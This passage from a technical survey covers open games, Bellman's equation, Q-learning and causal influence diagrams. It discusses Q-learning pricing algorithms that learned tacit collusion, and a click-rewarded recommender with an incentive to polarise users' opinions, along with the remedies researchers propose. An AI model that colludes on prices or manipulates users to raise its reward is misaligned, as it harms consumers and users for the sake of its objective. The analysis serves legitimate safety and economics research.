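Hedges turns the checker into a learner by replacing the diagnostic record with the player's numerical payoff. A separate program, the optimiser, then adjusts the strategy to increase this payoff. The optimiser attaches to the wires at the top of an open game with agency, so the game itself stays the same. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues describe the general pattern as a two-way process with a controller. The controller might be gradient descent for a neural network, and it is a selection function for a game.

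This change is enough for dynamic programming, a family of methods for planning a sequence of decisions. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set X of states, a set A of actions, a function f: X × A → X that gives the next state and a function U: X × A → ℝ that gives the immediate reward. A policy π assigns an action to each state. A value function V estimates the total reward from each state onwards, with each reward multiplied by β for every step it is delayed.

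Suppose a machine is either Sound or Worn, and each month its owner runs it or services it:

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Run | 6 | Worn |
| Worn | Run | 1 | Worn |
| Sound or Worn | Service | 0 | Sound |

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, turn a policy into an optic. When nothing is random, this is a lens from (X,ℝ) to (X,ℝ):

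get(x) = f(x,π(x))

put(x,r) = U(x,π(x)) + βr

The forward function moves to the next state. The backward function takes the value r of the future and adds the current reward, like the coutility q + βr in Hedges's thesis. A value function V is a costate, so placing it after the lens gives a new costate:

V′(x) = U(x,π(x)) + βV(f(x,π(x)))

This is Bellman's equation, the standard rule for improving an estimate of a policy's value. Each further copy of the lens looks one month further ahead. If β = 0.5, the owner always runs the machine and the first estimate is 0 for both states, the values develop as follows:

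| Copies of the lens | Value of Sound | Value of Worn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 1.75 |
| limit | 7 | 2 |

The owner can now improve the policy. Running a worn machine is worth 1 + 0.5×2 = 2, but servicing it is worth 0 + 0.5×7 = 3.5. Running is still better when the machine is sound. Under the new policy, the values rise to 8 for Sound and 4 for Worn, and no further change to the policy raises them.

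This procedure is policy iteration, because the values converge before the policy changes. Value iteration alternates between one value update and one policy improvement, and reaches the same answer. If the transitions are random, the backward function averages over the possible outcomes, and the construction needs optics instead of lenses.

The result shows that the engine already performed most of the steps of dynamic programming. When it checks a sequential game, it uses the later stages to calculate a payoff function for the earlier ones, as in Bellman's equation. The algorithm is neither new nor faster, and the proof that it converges is the classical one, in which each step shrinks the difference between two estimates by the factor β. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto do not know whether this argument can be derived from the structure of optics.

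In 2019, before the theory was worked out, Hedges and Wolfram Barfuss used open games to reproduce a model in which countries decide whether to cut emissions under the threat of climate collapse. The program's output matched that of Barfuss's own implementation, but Hedges recalls that it needed a lot of computation to converge.

### Learning without knowing the rules

Dynamic programming requires the agent to know f and U. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from experience instead. One method, Q-learning, keeps a table Q(x,a) with an estimated value for each action in each state. After taking action a in state x, receiving reward r and reaching state x′, the agent changes one entry:

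new Q(x,a) = (1−α)Q(x,a) + α(r + β × the largest Q(x′,a′) over all a′)

The learning rate α determines how much weight the new experience gets. Suppose the machine's owner has learned only that running a sound machine is worth 6, and every other entry is 0. With α = 0.5, servicing a worn machine once raises the entry for that action from 0 to 0.5×(0 + 0.5×6) = 1.5, although the immediate reward was 0.

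The 2022 paper treats Q-learning's table as a plain function and makes no real use of optics. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2024) does use them, by letting the optic for Bellman's equation depend on a sample of experience. The construction covers Q-learning, methods that average over complete trials, and deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table. It shows that these algorithms share a common form but does not improve their performance. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) presents related structures without category theory and leaves the categorical version to future work.

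The 2024 paper deals with a single agent. With several agents, the modeller can fix all the policies but one and let the remaining agent learn a best response, which is again dynamic programming and has strong convergence guarantees. If all the agents learn at once, there are few guarantees, because each agent's best response changes as the others learn. In matching pennies, best responses cycle. Hedges says that simultaneous learning usually works very well in practice but gives no data. In the Topos Institute's *A dynamic monoidal category for strategic games* (2022), updating is part of the composition itself, so joining two games also joins the rules their players use to revise their strategies.

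### Algorithms that learn to set prices

The best-documented application of open games to learning is a study of whether pricing algorithms can learn to collude. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) never mentions open games, but according to Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, the study used reinforcement learning software that Zahn had built with them and not yet released. CyberCat Institute's AI safety proposal also cites the study.

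Two simulated firms repeatedly choose from a grid of 20 prices. Each firm's Q-learning algorithm sees both prices from the previous round. The researchers measure collusion with an index:

M = (average profit − Nash profit) / (highest joint profit − Nash profit)

An index of 0 means that the firms earn what they would in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and 1 means that they earn as much as a perfect cartel. The researchers ran 250 training sessions at each of eight cost levels, and the average index was between 0.70 and 0.87. When they forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other responded with low prices, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This resembles the threats that support cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

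Training took more than two million rounds on average, so a firm would probably have to train its algorithm in a simulation before using it. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore paired algorithms that had trained with different partners. In an otherwise identical market, profits fell to roughly the Nash level. When the new rival also had different costs, the index fell by 72 per cent on average. Further learning restored collusion, but again took too long to be practical.

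The algorithms had adapted too closely to their training partners. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but punish price cuts in different ways, so an algorithm from one pair could not cooperate with one from the other. In open-game terms, each algorithm had learned a response to the payoff function that its partner's policy created, and a new partner created a different payoff function. Checking a trained pair for equilibrium would not reveal this weakness, because the check holds the partner's policy fixed.

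The algorithms still colluded with new partners when they could see only their own last price, at least at the higher cost levels. With less information, they had to learn simpler patterns that also worked against algorithms they had not trained with. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for competitors who coordinate the design of their algorithms.

*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) argues that firms would also have to make the same choices when initialising their algorithms. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that algorithms based on neural networks learn to collude faster than Q-learning in some runs. This could weaken the argument that learning in a real market takes too long.

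The 2022 study shows that software based on open games can support research of this kind, but it does not compare the software with an ordinary implementation of Q-learning, so it does not show that open games helped.

### The airline pilot and claims of speed

In 2025, CyberCat Institute finished a six-month pilot project with an unnamed major airline to set ticket prices while taking competitors' reactions into account. Each flight is a separate pricing problem, linked to others by connecting passengers and rival airlines, so the market divides naturally into components. The software can learn the best response to a competitor's fixed pricing policy, or learn both airlines' policies at once.

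The CyberCat Institute's *The Untapped Potential of Game Theory in Revenue Management* (2025) claims that this approach represents markets far more accurately than standard economic models. Neither this article nor Hedges's technical account gives figures for revenue, forecasting accuracy or running time. As of July 2026, the institute's archive of game theory posts contained no later report on the pilot.

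Most claims about speed also come from the developers. The institute says its software makes model-building "2 orders of magnitude" faster, but this concerns writing a model, not solving it. A fair test would give the same problem to modellers with and without the engine and time both groups. Some saving is plausible because, in the blockchain model, changing one validator's payment requires editing only one component, provided that its inputs and outputs stay the same.

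### Approximately optimal play

Learning algorithms often stop before they reach an optimum, and payoff estimates contain errors. Ghani therefore defines near-optimal play for any selection function. The approximate version T_ε(δ) of a selection function δ selects an option for a valuation k if δ selects that option for some valuation that differs from k by at most ε at every option.

The earlier options A, B and C are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. If ε = 0.25, an error could bring both A and B to 0.75, so T_ε(argmax) selects {A,B}. Ghani proves that T_ε(argmax) accepts only options whose value is within 2ε of the best. With finitely many options and real-valued payoffs, it accepts every option within that range, because an error can raise one option by ε and lower the others by ε.

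The definition also covers agents who do not maximise, such as the diner who orders the second most expensive wine. At these prices, the diner chooses B. With ε = 0.3, the approximate version accepts all three wines, because prices of 0.7, 0.8 and 0 would make A the second most expensive, and prices of 1, 0.2 and 0.3 would make C the second most expensive.

Ghani defines an approximate version of an open game G, written T_ε(G), with the same strategies and lenses. A strategy profile is an equilibrium of T_ε(G) in the context (x,k) if it is an exact equilibrium of G in the context (x,k′) for some payoff function k′ within ε of k. T_ε(G) is also an open game, so a modeller can compose it with others.

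In parallel composition, errors do not accumulate. Ghani proves that

T_ε(G⊗H) = T_ε(G)⊗T_ε(H)

whenever a program can tell whether two moves are the same, as it can for any finite set of moves. The reason is that each player's test uses only that player's own payoffs, so an error that makes one player's move optimal does not interfere with an error that does the same for the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always costs a player 1 compared with defecting. With ε below 0.5, (D,D) is therefore the only approximate equilibrium, but at ε = 0.5 all four profiles qualify. An approximate equilibrium can thus involve very different behaviour from an exact one.

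For sequential composition, Ghani assumes that coplay functions never enlarge differences between payoffs, because a stage that tripled payoffs on their way back would also triple the errors. Under this assumption, every equilibrium of T_ε(H∘G) is also an equilibrium of T_ε(H)∘T_ε(G). Ghani thinks the converse is unlikely to be provable.

The writer and the publisher show that the converse is false. Suppose the writer chooses Short and the publisher plans a high price for a long book and a low price for a short one. The writer gets 24 but would get 30 from a long book. Let ε = 5:

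| What may contain an error of 5 | Writer's best case for Short | Worst case for Long | Can Short be optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the writer's own payoffs | 29 | 25 | yes |
| the revenue, of which the writer gets 30 per cent | 25.5 | 28.5 | no |

The publisher's plan is optimal for a short book, so the profile is an equilibrium when the modeller approximates the two parts separately and then joins them. It is not an approximate equilibrium of the whole game, because an error of 5 in the revenue changes the writer's payoff by only 1.5. Approximating the parts separately can therefore accept profiles that are not approximate equilibria of the whole game.

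Ghani also uses approximation to measure how far apart two selection functions are. Replacing a player in a simultaneous game with one at a distance of at most ε changes the combined selection function by at most ε. This would be useful to a modeller who swaps one AI system for a similar one. In sequential games the difference can grow. Ghani says the growth is bounded but omits the proof. No one has implemented the theory yet, although the engine's diagnostic record already contains the difference between each player's payoff and the best payoff available.

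### Does composition make equilibria easier to find?

Even approximate Nash equilibria are hard to find in general, since the problem is PPAD-complete. Composition cannot remove this difficulty, because a modeller can write any payoff table as an open game. A fast method for finding mixed equilibria in all open games would therefore also work for all payoff tables.

Some games have a structure that makes them much easier to solve. If the owner of the machine plans for 20 months, choosing an action for each state in each month, there are 2⁴⁰ possible plans, more than a trillion. Dynamic programming works backwards and calculates only 80 values, one for each combination of month, state and action. The future depends on the past only through the machine's current state, so the calculation for each month needs only two numbers from the next month, one for each state. Hedges wanted composition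 to provide this kind of simple interface, but economists and engineers used it long before open games. If several players move simultaneously each month, dynamic programming also has to solve a game at every stage.

Ghani and colleagues hoped in 2016 that algorithms could use a game's compositional structure. Later work has connected composition to dynamic programming and reinforcement learning, which already had efficient algorithms. But neither the papers on optics nor the developers' accounts of the engine contain a method that uses composition to find equilibria faster than existing software, or a benchmark for testing one. For multi-agent learning, Hedges claims only that composition does not make the existing difficulties worse.

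### What the developers find difficult

Time is a recurring problem for open games, which record who moves before whom and what each player sees, but not when the moves happen. In the blockchain example, a proposer may delay a message to learn how the validators are voting, so the order of events depends on the players' choices. The developers could represent one such delay by changing the starting chain, but the modeller had to decide which delay to consider. The developers point out that game trees also have trouble with these situations. The current theory does not cover games in continuous time, such as those in which one player chases another.

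The engine is also hard to learn. Hedges calls the several slightly different definitions of an open game "understandably confusing", and the one in the code predates two papers that changed how its developers think about the subject. The goal is for experts in other fields to build models with only moderate programming experience, but Hedges says the tools are "still too intimidating for our target users". Hedges considers this a bigger problem than the unsolved mathematics, but says the real limit on progress is a shortage of people and funding.

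## How causal influence diagrams and causal games analyse incentives

A causal influence diagram is a graph of what affects what, and it can sometimes rule out an incentive before the modeller assigns any numbers. Calculating best responses in an open game, by contrast, requires the players' payoffs or goals. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to predict how machine learning systems will behave if they optimise their objectives.

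### Nodes, arrows and policies

A causal influence diagram has three types of node. Chance nodes stand for features of the environment, decision nodes for the agent's choices and utility nodes for what the agent maximises. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents a direct causal effect. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the arrow's source node when it decides.

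A policy assigns a decision, possibly at random, to each combination of values the agent observes. It plays the same role as a strategy in an open game.

One of the examples in *Agent Incentives* is a system that recommends posts to a user and earns a reward for clicks:

| Node | Type | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | chance | nothing |
| Model of original opinions | chance | original opinions |
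| Posts shown | decision | model of original opinions |
| Influenced opinions | chance | original opinions, posts shown |
| Clicks | utility | posts shown, influenced opinions |

The designers want the system to find posts that suit the user without changing the user's opinions to make clicks easier to get.

To calculate an optimal policy, the modeller would also need a function for each chance and utility node that computes the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and a random term. Many sets of functions fit the same graph, and the incentive tests use only the graph.

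### Four incentive concepts

A variable X has value of information for a decision D if the agent could get a higher expected utility by observing X before making the decision. To test for this, the modeller adds an arrow from X to D, if there is none, and checks whether X could still provide information about the utility that D affects, given D and the agent's other observations.

This check uses d-separation, a standard rule for reading causal graphs. Information can flow along a path in either direction, but a known variable on the path normally blocks it. A variable where two arrows meet head to head instead blocks the path unless the agent knows that variable or something it affects. For example, knowing that it rained doesn't help us guess whether the sprinkler was on until we see that the lawn is wet. If every path between X and the utility is blocked, observing X is useless. Deleting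 the arrows from all useless observations gives a pruned graph, which two of the other tests use.

| Concept | Meaning | Graphical test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | observing X would raise the attainable utility | X and the utility are not d-separated after adding X → D |
| Response incentive | under every optimal policy, changing X would sometimes change the decision | a directed path from X to D in the pruned graph |
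| Value of control | choosing how X is determined would raise the attainable utility | a directed path from X to a utility node in the pruned graph |
| Instrumental control incentive | the agent's decision can affect its utility by way of X | a directed path from D through X to a utility node |

The formal definition of the last concept compares two expected utilities. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the decision were d. An instrumental control incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

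E[U with X set to X_d | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

for some alternative d. For the recommender, the left side describes a user who sees the posts the system actually chose but holds the opinions that different posts would have produced. If this changes the expected number of clicks, opinions are a means by which the system can affect its reward.

Everitt and colleagues use an example to separate value of information from response incentives, which are easy to confuse. A program sees each applicant's gender and high school, predicts their university grade, and earns a reward for accuracy. Race affects which school an applicant attends, the school affects the applicant's education and hence the grade, and gender affects neither. Pruning therefore removes the arrow from gender to the prediction but keeps the one from the school. A path remains from race through the school to the prediction,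 so a response incentive on race is possible. Race has no value of information, however, because once the program knows the school, race adds nothing to its prediction of the grade. If the designers hide the school, the prediction can no longer respond to race, but the program could gain from learning it.

### Reading the recommender's graph

The recommender's only observation, its model of the user's opinions, is useful, so there is nothing to prune. The tests give these results:

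| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | possible | possible | possible | no |
| Model of original opinions | possible | possible | possible | no |
| Influenced opinions | not defined | no | possible | possible |
| Clicks | not defined | not defined | possible | possible |

Value of information is not defined for the last two variables because the decision affects them, so the system cannot observe them first. The system might benefit from different original opinions, but it has no way to change them. Influenced opinions are different, because the graph contains the path

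posts shown → influenced opinions → clicks

The system may therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that emotional users may be easier to predict, in which case the system could get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong feelings.

The proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the posts and the user's original opinions, rather than actual clicks. The new utility node has arrows from the posts shown and the model of original opinions, but none from influenced opinions, so the path through them is gone. The direct arrow from posts to predicted clicks remains, so the system still has a reason to choose posts the user would like.

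This works only if the prediction is about the original user. If engineers train the predictor on clicks from people whose opinions earlier posts have shifted, the reward again includes the effect of manipulation. Everitt and colleagues propose predicting how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. The redesigned graph keeps the arrow from posts to influenced opinions, so the system may still change opinions as a side effect, but it has no incentive to do so.

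### Possible incentives and actual ones

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. If a graph fails a test, no choice of functions for that graph produces the corresponding incentive (soundness), and if it passes, at least one choice does (completeness). So no test that uses only the graph can be more accurate.

If the graph is correct, a missing path rules out the incentive for an optimal agent, whatever the probabilities and utilities are, but a path that is present shows only that the incentive may exist. In the original recommender, for example, users might be so stubborn that no post changes their opinions. The path would still be in the graph, but the system would have no incentive to use it.

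The proofs cover graphs with one decision, which is enough to model a predictor or a system that chooses its whole policy at once. To model a recommender that makes a new choice every day, we must either treat it as choosing its whole policy at once or hold its policies for later days fixed. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes several of the same researchers, lists a 2022 paper with a complete test for value of information in some diagrams with several decisions.

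The tests can compare training methods even when applied to one decision at a time. *MONA* (2025) applies the test for instrumental control incentives to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and to one that optimises only its immediate reward and an approval score. When the ordinary agent chooses an action, paths run through every later state to every later reward, so it may have an incentive to control all of them. For the agent with the restricted objective, the paths end at the current state, reward and approval. The proof does not depend on the details of the task, but it does not show how much the restriction reduces performance. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same kind of diagram to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

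### Several agents and their decision rules

A diagram with one agent treats everyone else as part of the environment. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) instead assigns each decision and utility node to an agent. An agent's policy covers all its decisions, so in a Nash equilibrium the manager of the two factories must not be able to gain even by changing both parts of the policy at once.

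*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) also requires the arrows to represent causes. A modeller can use the resulting causal game to ask what would happen if someone intervened in it. A structural causal game also puts all randomness into separate variables, so the modeller can ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) instead builds a game from an existing causal model by treating agents' moves as interventions on it.

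Hammond and colleagues illustrate causal games with a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy, here with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system has data on the worker's education but not their temperament. The worker gets 5 from a job offer and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gets 3 from hiring a hard worker, -2 from hiring a lazy one, -1 from rejecting a hard worker and 0 from rejecting a lazy one.

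The firm's best policy depends on the worker's policy, but the ordinary graph does not show this. Hammond and colleagues therefore define a mechanised graph, which adds a node for each decision's rule and, for every other variable, a node for the probabilities or payoffs that govern it. An arrow from one of these added nodes to a decision rule means that the agent choosing the rule may need to take that node into account. In the job market, arrows run both ways between the worker's rule and the firm's. Arrows between the added nodes may form loops, unlike those in the original graph, and the different ways of choosing mutually consistent rules around a loop correspond to different equilibria.

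In the version of the mechanised graph based on best responses, each decision rule is separately a best response to all the others. Hammond and colleagues note that this gives the Nash equilibria when each agent has only one decision. When an agent has two, this version has the same defect as the original open games. The equilibrium definition that Koller and Milch use avoids the defect by comparing whole policies.

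### Interventions before and after agents choose

The extra nodes let a modeller distinguish two kinds of intervention. A post-policy intervention happens after the agents have fixed their policies, so the agents cannot adapt to it. A pre-policy intervention happens before the agents choose their policies, and they know about it when they choose.

Suppose the worker never goes to university, and the firm's hiring system accepts people without a degree but would reject anyone with one. This is an equilibrium, because the worker gets a job without paying for university and the firm never meets a graduate. If someone forces the worker to attend after the policies are fixed, the system rejects the worker, who ends with an average payoff of -1.5 because of the cost of university. If the firm knows beforehand that every worker must attend, it learns nothing about temperament from a degree. Hiring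 then gives the firm an average of 0.5 and rejecting gives -0.5, so it hires everyone. The worker's average payoff is then 5 - 1.5 = 3.5, which is 5 more than when the firm can't respond to the intervention.

The difference also matters for regulation. Hammond and colleagues model a proposed ban on British home insurers charging existing customers more than new ones. In their simplified market of two firms, renewing customers pay £244 before the ban. The ban would look harmless if the firms kept their renewal prices, but they know about it when they set prices and respond by raising them, one charging £288 and the other £250, because many customers never switch. The average benefit to customers falls from £52 to about £23. If the regulator also removes the cost of switching, both firms charge £224 and the benefit rises to £72.

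Some interventions are visible to only some agents. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) handle these by applying the changes in stages and fixing each agent's policy at the stage that agent can see. They prove that four basic operations are enough to build any intervention: changing a variable, changing the mechanism behind it, adding a variable and removing one. Calculating the results is intractable in general.

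The same method can represent commitment as an intervention that fixes one agent's decision rule and reveals it to the others. In the entry game, for example, an incumbent that reveals its source code fixes its rule at Fight before the entrant chooses. In the model, this commitment changes the game, whereas the empty threat is a choice within the original game.

### More subgames than a game tree

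Koller and Milch also gave a graphical test for whether the best rule for one decision, D, depends on the rule for another, D′. If it does not, a modeller can solve D first. The modeller can then split a large game into smaller ones and solve them in sequence, which Koller and Milch found could greatly reduce the computation needed to find equilibria.

Hammond and colleagues use this kind of relevance to define subgames. Part of a causal game is a subgame if it contains everything that matters for choosing the decision rules inside it, along with any variables on a directed path between its members. The variables outside it take fixed values. A subgame of a game tree, by contrast, must start at a position that the players know they have reached, even if the unknown details make no difference to anyone who still has to move.

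A version of the job market in which the firm cares only about education shows the effect. Suppose the firm gains 3 from hiring a graduate, 1 from hiring anyone else and 0 from rejecting. The firm announces that it will hire only graduates, so the worker always goes to university. This is a Nash equilibrium, since the worker would get 0 without a degree. But the threat to reject non-graduates is not credible, because the firm would gain 1 by hiring one.

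In the game tree, the firm cannot tell whether a worker without a degree is hard-working or lazy. No smaller subgame starts at its decision, so subgame perfection does not rule out the firm's threat to reject workers without a degree. In the causal game, temperament has no arrow to the firm's utility. Once the worker's education is fixed, the firm's decision and utility form their own subgame, and subgame perfection requires the firm to hire a worker without a degree. The worker can then skip university and get a payoff of 5.

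Every subgame of a tree has a counterpart in the equivalent causal game, but some subgames of the causal game have none in the tree. Subgame perfection can therefore be stricter in a causal game. The extra subgames can also make finding a Nash equilibrium exponentially faster in the best case, according to *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024).

They do not remove every implausible plan. In the used-car market, the buyer can still plan to refuse a price of 3. The seller's rule determines what a price reveals about the car's quality, so the buyer's decision is not a separate subgame. Hammond and colleagues leave sequential and perfect Bayesian equilibrium to future work.

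A game tree can still be clearer when different moves lead to very different continuations. A causal game has the same decision nodes whatever happens, so in the entry game the incumbent has an irrelevant choice even after the entrant plays Out, as in the basic open game.

### What the modeller has to supply

The incentive tests depend on a correct graph. Everitt and colleagues argue that designers often know much of it because they choose what a system observes and what earns it a reward. However, designers don't choose how posts affect people's opinions, and leaving that arrow out of the graph would remove the warning. Everitt and colleagues also note that the diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

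Recent work automates parts of constructing causal influence diagrams. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for adding value nodes to a causal graph, but someone must first supply the graph and identify which variables contribute value. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent drafts a diagram of its task, uses it to choose actions and revises it as it learns more. This saves human effort, but an agent that overlooks a harmful effect can also leave it out of the diagram.

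The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. A recommender that could gain one click in a million by changing opinions has the same graph as one that could double its clicks that way. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the 2021 analysis descriptive and proposes measuring how much an agent's behaviour changes when designers install an incentive. This measurement requires a working system, whereas a designer can inspect a graph before building one.

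The tests for incentives are incomplete when there are several agents. In 2023, Hammond and colleagues still listed extending the incentive concepts to games as future work. One difficulty is that information can have negative value in a game. If others know that an agent has learned something, they may change their behaviour in ways that leave that agent worse off. This cannot happen to an agent deciding alone.

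Finally, the standard definitions start from a graph of the whole system, and a test result for one part may not hold after the modeller adds another. Suppose the redesigned recommender runs for a second day, and engineers update its model of the user from the user's opinions that day. The first day's posts can now affect the second day's predicted clicks by influencing those opinions. This restores the path that the redesign removed, even though the reward rule is the same on both days.

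Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, relax the requirement for a complete graph. Their models can have open inputs, which are variables with no function or probabilities yet. A modeller joins two models by letting variables in the first supply the open inputs of the second. If the second model's decisions account for everything relevant that comes through these shared variables, the modeller can solve the second model first. The best value it can achieve for each input then becomes part of the first model's objective. With 1,000 policies in each model and 10 possible inputs, this means checking 10 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 cases instead of a million.

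This value function plays much the same role as k′ in the sequential composition of open games, but Benthall and Lujan assume the later decisions are optimal, whereas k′ uses whatever strategy the modeller is testing. The shared variables must also carry enough information. If a consumer's enjoyment next year depends on this year's spending as well as on savings, both have to pass from the first model to the second. The theory so far covers a single agent, and Benthall and Lujan leave games between several agents to later work.

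## The same AI incentive problem in three formalisms

A modeller who wants to study the incentives of an AI system can draw a game tree, a causal diagram or an open game. The recommender that Everitt and colleagues analysed is simple enough to model in all three ways. They did not assign numbers to it, so this example uses invented ones. All users start with moderate opinions. Neutral posts leave those opinions alone, while polarising posts make them more extreme:

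| Posts shown | Actual clicks | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 5 |
| Polarising | 7 | 4 |

Moderate users like polarising posts slightly less than neutral ones, which is why the predicted figure is only 4. But users with more extreme opinions click more, so the actual figure is 7.

### One recommender

The game tree has one decision with two branches, neutral posts and polarising posts. If the designers reward actual clicks, the payoffs are 5 for neutral and 7 for polarising, so the recommender shows polarising posts. If they reward predicted clicks, the payoffs are 5 and 4, so it shows neutral ones. Both answers are correct, but the tree omits opinions, so it does not explain why the choice of reward matters.

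In the causal influence diagram, arrows run from the posts to the users' opinions, and from both of these to clicks. The path through opinions shows, before the modeller enters any numbers, that the recommender may have an instrumental control incentive on them. The numbers then confirm it. To apply the definition, keep the polarising posts but give users the opinions they would have had after neutral posts. Clicks fall from 7 to 4. Everitt and colleagues point out that this corresponds to a natural indirect effect, the standard term for the part of a decision's effect that passes through a particular variable. The effect of switching from neutral to polarising posts has two parts:

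- different posts, with opinions unchanged: 4 − 5 = −1
- changed opinions: 7 − 4 = 3

Polarising posts have a total gain of 2, and the recommender chooses them only because they change opinions. The predicted reward removes the gain of 3 from that change, so polarising posts lose by 1.

As an open game, the recommender is a decision of type (1,1) → ({Neutral, Polarising}, ℝ), followed by a payoff function q and a counit that returns the payoff. When q counts actual clicks, q(Neutral) = 5 and q(Polarising) = 7, so argmax selects {Polarising}. To change the reward, the modeller replaces the payoff function with one where q(Neutral) = 5 and q(Polarising) = 4, and argmax then selects {Neutral}. The decision, the selection function and the counit stay the same.

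The modeller can also build the payoff box from two smaller boxes, one that turns posts into opinions and one that turns posts and opinions into clicks. Replacing the first with a box that always returns moderate opinions has the same effect as switching to the predicted reward. Splitting the payoff box gives the string diagram the same path from posts through opinions to clicks as the causal diagram. But no theorem about open games connects such a path to an incentive, so the modeller has to calculate the result with each version of the payoff box.

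### Two competing recommenders

Suppose a second platform now competes for the same users, and both recommenders earn a reward for actual clicks. If both show neutral posts, each gets 5 clicks. A platform that shows polarising posts while its rival stays neutral gets 7 and leaves the rival with 2. If both polarise, they compete for the same angry users and each gets 4:

| | Second platform: neutral | Second platform: polarising |
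|---|---|---|
| **First platform: neutral** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **First platform: polarising** | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

A platform that shows polarising posts earns 7 instead of 5 if its rival stays neutral, and 4 instead of 2 if its rival also shows polarising posts. The only equilibrium is therefore for both platforms to show polarising posts, although both would get more clicks if both stayed neutral.

In the game tree, one platform moves first and the other chooses without seeing that move. A single-agent causal influence diagram contains no strategic interaction, as *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains, so the modeller needs the multi-agent version. In the open game, the modeller places a second copy of the recommender's decision beside the first and replaces the payoff box with one that takes both platforms' posts as input.

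Competition also weakens the remedy that worked for a single recommender. Suppose each platform's owners can choose which reward to use, and the predictions take no account of the rival. A recommender with the predicted reward shows neutral posts, and one with the actual reward shows polarising posts. If the owners care about actual clicks, their choice of reward leads to these results:

| | Second platform rewards predicted clicks | Second platform rewards actual clicks |
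|---|---|---|
| **First platform rewards predicted clicks** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **First platform rewards actual clicks** | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |

The owners face the same dilemma as their recommenders. Each owner does better by rewarding actual clicks, whatever the other does. An analysis of one recommender can show that the predicted reward removes the recommender's incentive to change opinions, but it can't show that a competing platform would adopt that reward.

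### Changing the rules

Suppose a regulator charges a platform the equivalent of 3 clicks for showing polarising posts. In a causal game, the modeller can work out the effect of this charge both with and without retraining the recommenders. If the recommenders keep their existing policies, both go on polarising and each platform's payoff falls from 4 to 1. If their owners retrain them under the new rule, both switch to neutral posts, because these now earn more than polarising ones whatever the rival does (5 rather than 4 against a neutral rival, and 2 rather than 1 against a polarising one). Each platform's payoff then rises from the original 4 to 5.

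An open game allows the same two calculations. The modeller replaces the payoff box and then either keeps the old strategy profile or finds the new equilibria. However, the definition of an open game has no separate concept of intervention. Counterfactual questions are harder. To work out how many clicks a particular user would have produced after seeing different posts, the modeller must hold that user's other circumstances fixed. Structural causal games allow this, but neither the original nor the Bayesian definition of open games includes a procedure for it.

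A modeller can use game trees to answer some of these questions. Hammond and colleagues describe how to intervene in a tree by replacing the probabilities at one position, but the new probabilities can depend only on earlier events in the tree. Answers to counterfactual questions can also differ between two trees that describe the same game. The modeller can avoid this by moving all chance events to the start of the tree.

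A question about an intervention may also have several answers. If the charge is 2 clicks instead of 3, neutral and polarising posts are equally good for each platform, whatever its rival does. All four profiles are equilibria, so a platform's payoff may be 5 or 2, compared with 4 before the charge. *Causality and Game Theory* (Smithline, 2025) argues that the result in such cases should be a set of answers, because the game alone does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. Choosing one answer requires a further assumption about how the players settle on an equilibrium.

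### One model for both platforms

Now remove the charge and suppose that both platforms let the same AI model choose their posts, and that its developer trains it to maximise their total clicks. In an open game with agency, the modeller regroups the two decisions under one player and sums the two rewards, as Capucci and colleagues suggest for coalitions. The player now compares four strategies:

| First platform's posts | Second platform's posts | Total clicks |
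|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 10 |
| Neutral | Polarising | 9 |
| Polarising | Neutral | 9 |
| Polarising | Polarising | 8 |

Here argmax selects neutral posts for both platforms. The arena that describes the market has the same moves, information and clicks as before, and only the number of agents has changed, from two to one.

Causal games handle this change at least as easily. The modeller assigns both decision nodes and both utility nodes to one agent and leaves every arrow in place. Mishra and colleagues define an agent's expected utility as the expected sum of its utility variables, so the model adds the clicks automatically. In a game tree, the modeller gives both decisions to one player and adds the payoffs at each leaf. The original open games had trouble with changing who counts as an agent, and the repaired version handles it no better than the other two formalisms.

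Sharing a model does not always lead to neutral posts. The result depends on how the model makes its choices:

| How the shared model behaves | How to represent it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It maximises the total clicks of both platforms | regroup the decisions and add the rewards | both neutral |
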